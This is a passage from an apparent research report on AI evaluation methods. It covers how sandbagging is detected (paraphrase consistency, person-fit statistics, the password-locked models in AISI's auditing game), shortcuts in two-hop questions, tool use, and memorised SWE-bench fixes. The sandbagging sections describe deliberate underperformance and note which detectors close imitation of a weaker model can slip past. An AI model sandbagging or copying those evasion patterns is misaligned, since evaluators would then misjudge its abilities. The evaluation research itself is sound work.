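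This design needs no composite task, because the correct plain answer shows the skill directly. However, it can't catch a model that fails both versions of a question, or one whose reasoning gives no sign of the decision to fail.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is simpler but produces poor evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked a range of models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Cedar, a model the Institute had trained to underperform unless its input contained a password, denied being password-locked. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the ordinary model Cedar was made from, falsely confessed on three of the eleven questions, and a smaller Llama model did so on six.

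### Checks that need no dependency claim

Some methods check the answers themselves for signs of concealment, so they work whether or not any composite task requires the skill. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues presented one such method, Cross-Context Consistency (C³), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Evaluators ask the same question in several paraphrases, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between the lists. A large average is a sign of sandbagging. According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, the paper that sets out the method, a model that lacks a capability is confused in the same way each time, while one that feigns weakness has to choose how to fail each time, so its answers vary more.

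A companion study, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, reports that C³ caught 67 percent of sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones. The chance that a flagged case is sandbagging therefore depends on how common sandbagging is. If one case in ten is sandbagging, about 60 percent of flagged cases are real, but if one in a hundred is, only about 12 percent are.

The same study shows how other detectors can seem to work when they don't. One detector, trained on deceptive and honest text, caught 89 percent of cases when the sandbagging and honest answers came from different models, but only 2 percent when they came from the same model, because it had learned to tell the models apart. Another common method has a trusted model read the answers and rate how suspicious they look, but its ratings largely tracked whether the answers were wrong. Such a monitor would count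 the sales agent's failed exercises as evidence that the agent had failed them on purpose.

The premise behind C³ is also open to doubt. Wu and colleagues, who use the same abbreviation for their own measure, found that honest errors tend to be less stable than correct answers when the context changes. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, since one study compares feigned errors with honest ones, the other compares honest errors with correct answers, and they vary the questions in different ways. But if a hard question makes an honest model give scattered answers, an evaluator could mistake its ignorance for pretence. C³ is more reliable when evaluators can compare the suspect model with an honest one that is about equally bad at the same questions.

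Person-fit statistics look for inconsistency between questions instead of between paraphrases. They come from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from a large table of right and wrong answers. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

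where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88 percent chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12 percent chance on one of difficulty 3. If it keeps failing the first sort and passing the second, its answers are improbable for *any* single level of ability, however ordinary its total score. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable they are.

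The researchers tried this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a refusal counts as the correct answer. They told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, and set the alarm to flag 10 percent of ordinary models. It caught 90 percent of runs where the model became cautious about only one category of harm, and 97 percent of those where a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35 percent when the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like an ordinary one that refuses more. A second check, which compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84 percent of these uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97 percent of each kind. But the second check needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, and when both checks are used, either one can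 flag an honest model.

These rates are rough, since each combination of prompt and scope had only 10 or 11 runs. The models also only refused more often than usual, which is different from hiding a skill. A person-fit statistic also needs a test with varied questions. If the sales agent hides its regression skill in a broad test, its failures may stand out against its other answers. But if every question is a regression exercise and it fails nearly all of them, it looks like any other model that can't do regression.

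Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, looked for the same kind of pattern in tests of ability. They trained a small model on the answers of a weaker one and adjusted the strength of the effect until the two had similar scores. On multiple-choice reasoning, the weakened model solved 41 percent of the hardest third of the questions, while the naturally weak model solved 15 percent. The weakened model therefore failed more easy questions than expected for a model with its score. When the researchers lowered the score further, up to 97 percent of the new wrong answers were the same letter.

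However, when the model had to call a software tool with the right arguments, its errors closely resembled those of the weak model. Like those tasks, regression exercises in code have no answer letters, so an agent that hides the skill there might make mistakes that look equally natural.

Gan and colleagues also found a case where a below-chance score is a useful warning. They asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer at a set fraction of their ability. When they asked for 20 or 30 percent, each model scored 1.2 percent on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, two of the three small models scored well below chance, but only when told to pick the least likely answer. A below-chance score doesn't show why a model avoided the right answers, and a model can avoid detection by answering more questions correctly.

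### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game shows how these methods fare against a model built to defeat them. For the final game, the team preparing the models made two that underperformed, Cedar and Oak. The team started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained both to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the input contained a password. It trained Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next word as well as the words it chose. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and its password, a string of otherwise unused symbols, restored its full ability.

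Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles that involved tools. It did badly when the description of the tools had the usual four-space indentation, but did well with two-space indentation, which served as its password.

The other three models were honest, but the team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple switched between languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked much larger than it was.

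The detecting team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It caught Oak, cleared Cedar and accused all three honest models. Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar because its mistakes were the kind a weaker model makes. The team also looked for prompts that produced surprising improvements, but Cedar improved less than both Yew and the small model the team used as an honest reference. C³ and person-fit statistics were not part of the game, but close imitation should be hard to detect with them too, because a model that copies a weaker one well enough also copies its inconsistencies and its pattern of easy and hard questions.

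The accusation against Yew is the closest parallel to the sales agent case. The detecting team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable than the small reference model, so it found Yew's ordinary blunders suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed. Yew had no hidden ability. The team was wrong about what the model should be able to do, just as evaluators are wrong about the sales agent if its forecast never needed a regression.

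Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also caused high readings, and the team did not trust the readings enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team could train the models. It took one task that a model had struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution, and kept the version with the largest improvement. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, roughly in line with how much it had been holding back, and the team identified it correctly.

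But Baobab, though honest, gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The small reference model also gained 10 points on part of a reasoning test. A worked solution can show an honest model how to lay out an answer or use a tool, and so bring out ability the model wasn't hiding. It can also supply the answer. In tic-tac-toe, a single demonstration brought most models to nearly 100 percent because it contained the moves they needed to repeat. Keeping the best of many versions makes such gains look even larger.

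The size of a gain also doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by 35 points, although its password raised it by only 13. Training on other tasks didn't help with Oak, because it underperformed so selectively.

The game had one detecting team and ten models, including those from an earlier trial round, so its results don't establish a general detection rate. Its sandbagging models were also unusual because they followed a trained reflex and didn't need to reason about when to fail, which leaves less evidence in their transcripts. But a password lock may also be easier to undo by training than a strategy that a model adopts for its own reasons.

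Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can show that it was there. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often lack the access to do this. The Institute still wants to be able to detect sandbagging, because a model that does it may be deceptive in other ways.

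## Shortcuts and tools that replace the skill

The evaluators should respond differently to each of the sales agent's ways of forecasting without a regression. Adding up the previous December's receipts is a legitimate alternative method, because it would work for many other shops. Suppose the evaluators generated the records with a program that always makes December's sales 1.6 times November's. An agent that notices the pattern and multiplies by 1.6 has taken a shortcut, because the pattern is an accident of the test item and the method will fail on a real shop. The forecasting function is a tool that performs the subtask for the agent, so it is neither the agent's own method nor a shortcut.

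Evaluators can remove a shortcut by writing a better test item, and they can withhold a tool. An alternative method is harder to rule out because it is a normal way to do the task, and blocking it makes the task less realistic.

Whether a method counts as a shortcut sometimes depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) presents a test for agents that answer questions by searching, such as "Who is the father of Kane?" An agent may find a page that mentions Kane and Graham Cornes together, and so get the answer without following the intended chain of facts. The test is meant to exclude such shortcuts, but it accepts any valid chain and gives extra credit to an agent that fills in a step from its own knowledge, as long as it also searches. This makes sense for ranking search agents, but if an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can find the missing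 step by searching, filling it in from memory is also a shortcut.

### Questions meant to need two facts

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from two-hop questions, which require a solver to find one fact and use it to look up another. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, consists mostly of such questions. The standard version provides ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, of which two contain the necessary facts and eight are distractors. In a "bridge" question, a person, place or thing links the two useful paragraphs.

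*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) examined whether solvers had to make the link. Models were far smaller then, but most of the findings concern the questions, so they still apply.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended solution starts with a paragraph about the Lomako Forest Reserve, which protects bonobos. The solver then turns to the paragraph about bonobos and finds their former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

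The solver can answer the question without seeing the paragraph about the reserve, and so without knowing what the reserve protects. The eight distractors describe a site with rare plants, a French town with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, a geological reserve, and three islets or reserves around Saint Barthélemy. One mentions goats and another tortoises, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal, and the answer has to be an animal's former name. If one distractor described another animal whose name had changed, a solver that hadn't seen the reserve paragraph would have to guess between two names, and if all eight did, it would be right only one time in nine.

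Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand according to what made a one-step answer possible. They set aside 4 because the recorded answers were wrong or ambiguous.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? The distractors include other universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one. |
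| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had only one founder. |
| One fact from the start | 8% | When did a particular album by the band Poison come out? |

Weak distractors and redundant evidence call for different repairs. A question with weak distractors may require both facts once the solver has to search all of Wikipedia, which describes many actresses with government positions. Whether the question requires the linking skill therefore depends on the text supplied with it. Changing that text doesn't fix redundant evidence, because the question itself contains more information than the solver needs.

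The researchers also built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten separately and took its answer from the one it estimated was most likely to contain it. It scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The best model on the public leaderboard scored about 70. The one-paragraph model still scored 52 when the researchers cut each question to five words, beginning with the question word. People scored 87 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82 on the same questions with one of the two useful paragraphs missing.

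A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a solver can link facts. If a solver with the skill always answers bridge questions correctly and one without it answers 70 percent correctly, a correct answer to a randomly chosen question multiplies the odds that the solver has the skill by only about 1.4. Adding more questions of the easy kinds helps little. The evaluators learn far more from the solver's score on the 27 percent that need both facts, although the solver could still guess between two or three plausible answers on some of those.

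Stronger distractors were hard to find. Min and colleagues used as distractors the eight paragraphs that the one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer, and the model's score fell from 67 to 47. But after they trained it on questions with these distractors, its score recovered to 60. When they restricted the distractors to the same type of subject as the paragraph containing the answer, such as people, the original model's score fell to 41, but the retrained model still reached 58. The new distractors lowered the score of a model trained on the old ones, but they did not make the link necessary. An evaluator who tested only the original model would have greatly underestimated the bypass rate for solvers that could train on similar questions.

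### Deleting part of the question

A model can also face a two-hop question without any paragraphs to read, so that it has to recall both facts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions for *Hopping Too Late*, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model should get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. It might instead answer correctly because it tends to name famous people, or because it has learned a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono.

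To detect these shortcuts, the researchers deleted part of the question. They asked for "The spouse of the performer", without the song, and "The spouse of Imagine", without the relation between song and singer. If a model still answered Yoko Ono in either case, they removed the question from that model's set. Across six models from the Llama and Pythia families, 86 to 90 percent of the questions remained.

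This test is easy to run and needs no access to the training data, but it can err in both directions. The researchers looked only at the model's most likely answer, so they would miss a shortcut that made Yoko Ono the second most likely answer to the shortened question and made the difference between a right and a wrong answer to the full one. A model might also sensibly read "the spouse of Imagine" as "the spouse of Imagine's singer" and carry out both steps. The filter would then discard a case of the skill it was meant to isolate.

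A stricter filter excludes questions whose starting point and answer appear together in the training text, because a model that has often read about Imagine and Yoko Ono in the same passage may have connected them without Lennon. But outside evaluators rarely have the training text and must search a substitute. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that require two facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Since nobody had written down the starting point together with the answer, the successes are strong evidence that the models linked the two facts.

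A model can answer each half of a question correctly and still fail the whole question. Biran and colleagues collected such cases, then copied the model's internal state from a later stage of processing back to an earlier one, which gave it another chance to look up the second fact. In up to 66 percent of the failures, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Because the researchers could choose the best pair of stages for each question, this figure is an upper limit on how well any single pair would work. Still, it suggests that the models often identified the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, too late to look up the second fact.

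*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller explanation. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models learned every individual fact but saw only some of them combined into two-hop questions. They eventually answered new questions correctly if they had seen the second fact used as the second step of another question, but kept failing if they had seen it only on its own. The researchers concluded that the later layers had learned to state an answer already found, not to use an intermediate result to find one. The models did much better when the researchers reused the same layers for both steps.

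Linking facts is not a single skill, at least in models of this kind. A model may link facts reliably in one part of its knowledge and fail in another, so its score on a composite task built from the first part is weak evidence of how it would score on a component test built from the second.

Linking facts can be difficult for a model even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last is a question about a birth year. For example, a model might have to say when Dora was born after reading that Ben was born in 1962 and Dora was born in the same year as Ben. The test uses three people with stated birth years so that guessing scores 33 percent, instead of the 50 percent it would score with two. Models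 with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments), did not reliably beat guessing. The largest models of the standard design reached about 50 percent, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added.

These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the result doesn't show what those systems can do. For an evaluator, model size matters less than whether the model may write out its reasoning. Once it has written "Dora was born in the same year as Ben", it needs only one more step to answer the question. A composite task that requires a model to link two facts silently may therefore no longer require that skill if the model can write down intermediate steps.

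### The cheapest route for a search agent

A long chain of clues doesn't guarantee that a question requires a long search. Test designers use such chains to try to challenge today's search agents, which can write notes and run dozens of searches. But if a question describes a scientist through five clues, each leading to the next, and one of them gives the exact title of her doctoral thesis, an agent can search for that title and ignore the rest.

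Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, formalise this. They call a set of clues identifying if only one answer fits all of them. For a solver that relies only on what it retrieves, the least search that the question demands is

cheapest route = min over identifying sets P of (searches needed to verify P)

The minimum is taken over every identifying set, including those the designer didn't think of. In the example, the thesis title alone is an identifying set, so the easiest route may be a single search, even if the designer intended an elaborate chain.

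The researchers control four risks when they write questions. One clue may be so specific that it gives the answer away, or one web page may confirm several clues at once. Names and numbers in the question may let the agent skip the searches meant to uncover them. The agent may also name the answer from memory before finding any evidence. The researchers therefore choose obscure subjects, draw facts from different sources, leave out intermediate names and replace exact values with vaguer ones, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century".

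Removing these controls one after another raised accuracy on 3,000 questions from 64 to 92 percent. In successful runs, the average number of searches fell from 92 to 31, and the share in which the agent named the answer before finding it rose from 13 to 26 percent. Vague clues also make a question harder for an agent that follows the intended chain, so some of the 28-point gain in accuracy probably came from making that chain easier to follow, and the gain shouldn't be read as a bypass rate.

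How much an agent searches is a poor guide to what a question requires. In one existing dataset that Deng and colleagues tested, successful runs used about 50 searches on average, but the right answer first appeared after two or three rounds. The agent may have spent the rest of the run checking an answer it already had, or following unnecessary leads.

### Tools that do the subtask

Tools differ in how much of a subtask they take over. A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, so the model doesn't have to do the calculations itself. With a library function, such as the sales agent's forecasting function, the model doesn't have to write the program either. A search engine can supply a fact or method that the model doesn't know, or even a finished answer. An agent can also pass the subtask to another model, and the result then shows at most that the other model has the skill.

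A debate about puzzles shows which parts of a task a tool can do and which parts the model still has to do. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on this and similar puzzles without tools. Their performance on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The shortest solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around the fortieth.

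A model that understands the puzzle perfectly could still make this early mistake. If it errs on one move in 40, it will complete all 255 moves correctly in fewer than two of every thousand attempts. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, emphasise a result from the original study that supports this explanation. The models still failed at about the same point when the researchers gave them the correct algorithm.

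Khan and colleagues then let models run code to solve River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, also solved the versions with up to five pairs using the interpreter. At 20 pairs, GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and submitted the invalid result. o4-mini's first plan was also flawed, but it found the flaw by simulating the plan and switched to another.

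These are individual runs, so they show what each setup can do but not how often. They suggest that the interpreter removed both models' need to track every passenger in their own text, but that at 20 pairs a model still had to recognise a bad plan.

To replace the skill, a tool also has to take over the step that the model is bad at. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models a tool that kept track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but it did not delay the collapse in their performance as the puzzles got harder. The models still had to choose every move.

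Comparisons on larger tests give similar results. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research-level mathematics questions to GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 68 with web search alone and 90 when it also had a code interpreter. The second run also used a higher effort setting, so the interpreter may not account for the whole gain. Without the interpreter, the model often used up its budget on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. The lower score therefore reflects both poor use of the budget and mathematics that the model could not do by itself. Earlier models had generally done worse with code enabled, because they tried to solve the questions by brute force and ran out of time.

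In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), by contrast, giving models an interpreter changed their scores on a set of programming problems by between −1 and +1.7 percentage points. Only OpenAI's o3-pro showed a gain too large to attribute to chance, and it used the interpreter in just 25 of 820 attempts. The effect was probably small partly because these problems test whether a model can write a program, and an interpreter only runs one. o3-pro's rare use of the interpreter also shows why it is unsafe to assume that an available tool accounts for a model's success.

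Researchers can separate the skill of writing a program from the skill of running it by having the model act as its own interpreter. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested two arrangements on the puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking*. In one, a model wrote a program and a real interpreter ran it. In the other, the model wrote the program and then worked out itself what the program would do. If a model succeeds only in the first arrangement, it can write the solution but cannot carry it out.

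*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar comparison. A coding model from xAI scored 47.7 percent both when it reasoned in words and when it simulated its own code, and 56 percent when an interpreter ran the code. The researchers take this as a sign that running the code matters more than writing it. But the first two scores cover 350 answers and the third only 284, because the researchers left out answers they could not parse. If the missing 66 counted as wrong, the score with the interpreter would be 45 percent, lower than the other two.

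### The model or the whole system

Researchers disagree about whether a test that allows tools measures the capability of the model or of the whole system. Khan and colleagues want to judge the model and its tools together. In their view, a ban on code forces the model to write out thousands of steps, so the test measures the effect of the ban rather than the model's reasoning. People rarely work that way either, and the system has solved the problem whichever part did the arithmetic. This view suits an evaluator who must decide whether a product is dangerous, since a criminal using it will have the tools too.

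A model should be tested alone because a tool can make a system look as though its model has improved. *SciDA* (2025), a test of scientific calculation, reports an average score of 30.2 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a code interpreter and 40.2 with one. The researchers write that the interpreter strengthens the model's "inherent numerical stability". But the model was the same in both tests, and its own arithmetic did not change. The ten-point gain came from combining the model with the interpreter, and it would disappear without the interpreter.

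Comparing models that have the same tools can still reveal something about the models. Song and colleagues gave the same tools to reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, and the reasoning models did consistently better. The interpreter cannot explain the difference, since both groups had the same one. However, the difference may reflect how well the models use the tool rather than how well they would do without it.

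This choice determines whether the sales agent's forecast requires regression. If the evaluators attribute the skill to the system and define it as getting a regression fitted by any means, calling the function counts as having the skill. If they attribute it to the model and define it as writing the regression, the model can bypass the skill by calling the function, so the claim that the forecast requires the skill is false while the function is available. Either definition works if the exercises use it too.

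| Solver in the forecasting job | Solver in the exercises | What a good forecast and failed exercises suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the function | Agent with the function | A puzzle, if calling the function would have solved the exercises |
| Agent with the function | Agent without it | No puzzle, because the function may have fitted the regression |
| Agent without the function | Agent without it | A puzzle only if the agent had no other way to make the forecast |

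The mistake in the second row is easy to make, because evaluators naturally give an agent its usual tools for a realistic job and remove them for a short exercise.

Even the first row does not show that the *model* can write a regression. If the function would have solved the exercises, the agent failed to use a tool that it apparently used in the forecast. The evaluators could reasonably ask whether the failure was deliberate, but the ability the agent might be hiding is calling the function. The same holds if the agent passes its forecasting to a helper model. The system can fit regressions while the helper is available, and the agent might be hiding its ability to delegate, but it cannot be hiding a regression skill that only the helper has.

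## Solutions remembered from training or found during the run

The sales agent can also pass by submitting a forecast that someone else has already made. It might remember a published analysis of the shop's records from training, or find one on the web during the run. Either way, it skips the regression and nearly everything else in the task.

The model might instead remember only a useful fact, such as that one promotion drives this shop's December sales. It still has to produce an estimate, but it no longer has to work out which records matter. This memory undermines the claim that the forecast requires exploring unfamiliar data, but hardly affects the claim that the forecast requires regression.

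Evaluators call it *contamination* when a model has been exposed to test items or their solutions, in training or during the test. The two kinds of exposure need different precautions. Disconnecting the agent from the internet stops it from looking up the analysis, but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Using records newer than the model rules out exposure in training, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent may still find a solution during the test.

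### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on remembered solutions comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of a public Python project have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It must change the code to pass hidden tests, some of which fail on the old code and check the fix, while others check that the rest of the project still works.

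An agent normally has to find the faulty code, work out a repair and write it. An agent that remembers the developers' fix can skip the first two steps and write the fix from memory. Many models have had the chance to memorise these fixes, because AI developers commonly train on public code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. GPT-5, which knew the solutions, questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and had 15 turns per problem to try different prompts. Judge models graded the responses and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix when given only the problem's identifier. Opus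 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. The results show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many, because OpenAI did not publish how often the models reproduced this material.

OpenAI also found a case where a model recalled only a helpful part of a solution. One problem's hidden tests require a new parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. The model still had to write the code, but even an excellent programmer who didn't remember the name would struggle to guess it and would probably fail. A pass on a problem like this is therefore better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and judged that the tests for 35.5 percent of them enforced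 implementation details like this one.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall solutions. Human experts split each problem description into pieces and showed them to a model round by round, starting with the broadest. The model had no access to the project's code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet supplied. They graded the evidence by whether the model named the affected files or functions, described the logic of the repair, or produced content from the fix or its tests. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of the problems, and recalled part of the fix or tests on more than 18 percent.

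Naming the right file is the weakest of these signs, because someone who knows a project well can often guess from a bug report where the fault lies without having seen the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time for SWE-bench problems and up to 53 percent for files from outside the benchmark. Some of the 65 percent may therefore reflect general familiarity with the projects.

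The 18 percent is harder to explain that way. If recalling part of a fix were always enough to pass, a model that could not repair code would have a bypass rate of at least 18 percent on a randomly chosen problem. Using the other numbers from the earlier sales agent calculation, an agent that solved one such problem and then failed the component test would have at most a 32 percent chance of having the skill. A high score on the whole benchmark is better evidence than a single success. A model that solves 70 percent of the problems but can recall part of the fix for only 20 percent must be solving most of them in some other way.

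### Recall without an advantage

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of 140 public Python projects, and tested whether memorisation helped models on it. They gave each model the first 40 percent of a block of changed lines from the project developers' work and asked it to write the rest. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if it was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

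Claude Opus 5.5 passed this mark on 19.2 percent of the blocks, Claude Fable 5 on 15.1 percent, Claude Opus 5 on 14.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 on 4.9 percent. The models from other companies were below 2 percent. Opus 5.5 also completed the most chains, and its memory may be why it ranked first.

However, Cuadron and Gupta found no evidence that memorisation changed the ranking. Opus 5.5's chain completion rate was 4.6 percentage points lower in the 56 projects whose code it had reproduced than in the others (95 percent interval from 17.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher). Opus 5's rate was 8.9 points higher in its memorised projects, but that interval also included zero. The intervals are wide enough that memory could still have had a substantial effect, and the researchers warn that the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was none. The memorised projects may also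 have been harder or easier than the rest for other reasons.

These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, since the two teams tested different models on different benchmarks. Cuadron and Gupta's agents also had to satisfy 20 requests in a row, so remembering one change would rarely have been enough. A language model wrote those requests from the developers' tests, and the new text may have been less likely to prompt a memory than the original bug report.

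### Whether a run depended on memory

When shown the beginning of each block of the developers' code, Opus 5.5 continued 27 of the blocks exactly. But when it had to solve the same requests as an agent, its solutions contained on average only 20 percent of the lines in those blocks.

A model that can recall a solution therefore has a possible bypass, but may not use it in a given run. Even if it does use it, it might have passed anyway. This is the same distinction that separates using a regression from needing one. To find out whether success depends on memory, evaluators have to compare the same agent on the same tasks with its memory usable and with its memory made useless:

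dependence on memory = P(pass | memory usable) − P(pass | memory useless)

Chen and colleagues came close to this comparison by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near each bug so it looked different but behaved the same. They left the bugs and the hidden tests unchanged.

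| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 problems with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its larger drop is not directly comparable with the others.

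Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the description made almost no difference. But strange names may also make code harder to read, even for an agent that has never seen it. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's pass rate stayed at 17.27 percent, which suggests that the disguise did little harm. However, the check was small, with one model and only 19 successes. If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on the older problems, the model would have lost only four or five, and chance could easily hide a drop of that size.

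The drop also reflects more than the loss of recalled fixes, because knowing a project's layout helps any programmer. The two models that the researchers analysed in detail spent more than 80 percent of their extra actions in disguised projects exploring the code. In one example, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. Familiarity with the original project had saved it from searching for the fault, but it could still do that search when the project was disguised.

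Even a clean measurement of this drop would not give the bypass rate, q. The drop measures how much memory helps agents that can often do the work, while q concerns an agent that lacks the skill. A good programmer may gain nothing from remembering a fix that a bad programmer would need. The pass rate on the disguised projects is more useful for judging skill than the size of the drop, because those passes are much less likely to come from memory.

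### Tests for memorisation and their errors

A model can complete a partial patch without having memorised it, because much code is repetitive and the first 40 percent of a change is often enough to predict the rest. Cuadron and Gupta therefore ran the same test on code from the same projects that developers wrote after each model's training cutoff. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did about as well on this newer code as on the benchmark, so their few near-verbatim continuations are not evidence of memorisation.

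The researchers also tested older code from the same projects but outside the benchmark. Opus 5.5 reproduced 13.8 percent of it, which was not clearly different from the result for the benchmark code once the samples were matched by project. The model seems to have remembered the projects in general rather than the benchmark's solutions. However, nearly all of the benchmark's changes were also older than the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen both kinds of code.

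The test can also miss solutions remembered from training. Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests to recite source text, and a model may remember how a fix works but not its wording.

Another approach compares the agent's finished solution with the developers' own. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for tasks that involved reorganising code or writing tests. Its main measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of added lines shared by both solutions divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. Successful solutions to the reorganisation tasks averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For the test-writing tasks, the averages were 0.08 to 0.11. Copied solutions would have clustered near 1.0, but the researchers saw no such cluster.

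Raghavendra and colleagues describe the reorganisation solutions as sharing a third to a half of their added lines with the reference, but the scores imply more overlap than that. If two solutions are equally long, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 means that about half of the lines in each also appear in the other, and 0.51 means about two thirds. This overlap still doesn't make copying likely, because most of these tasks prescribed an interface that the new code had to provide, so independent programmers would also write many of the same lines. The comparison is good at catching word-for-word copying but poor at catching less exact recall, because an agent that remembers which file to edit and what to do there can still write a solution that looks entirely original.

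Song's method instead checks whether a model gives the same answer in separate sessions. A memorised fix should be the same every time, while one the model works out should vary, because the hardware introduces small differences even with random sampling turned off. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified problems, five times each. For two problems, all five answers were identical to each other and the same as or close to the developers' fix. The model wrote them in under six seconds on average, without any visible analysis, though it was given only the problem description. For a third, the answers were nearly identical to each other but unlike the developers' fix, perhaps because the model remembered someone else's solution. For the other six, the answers varied.

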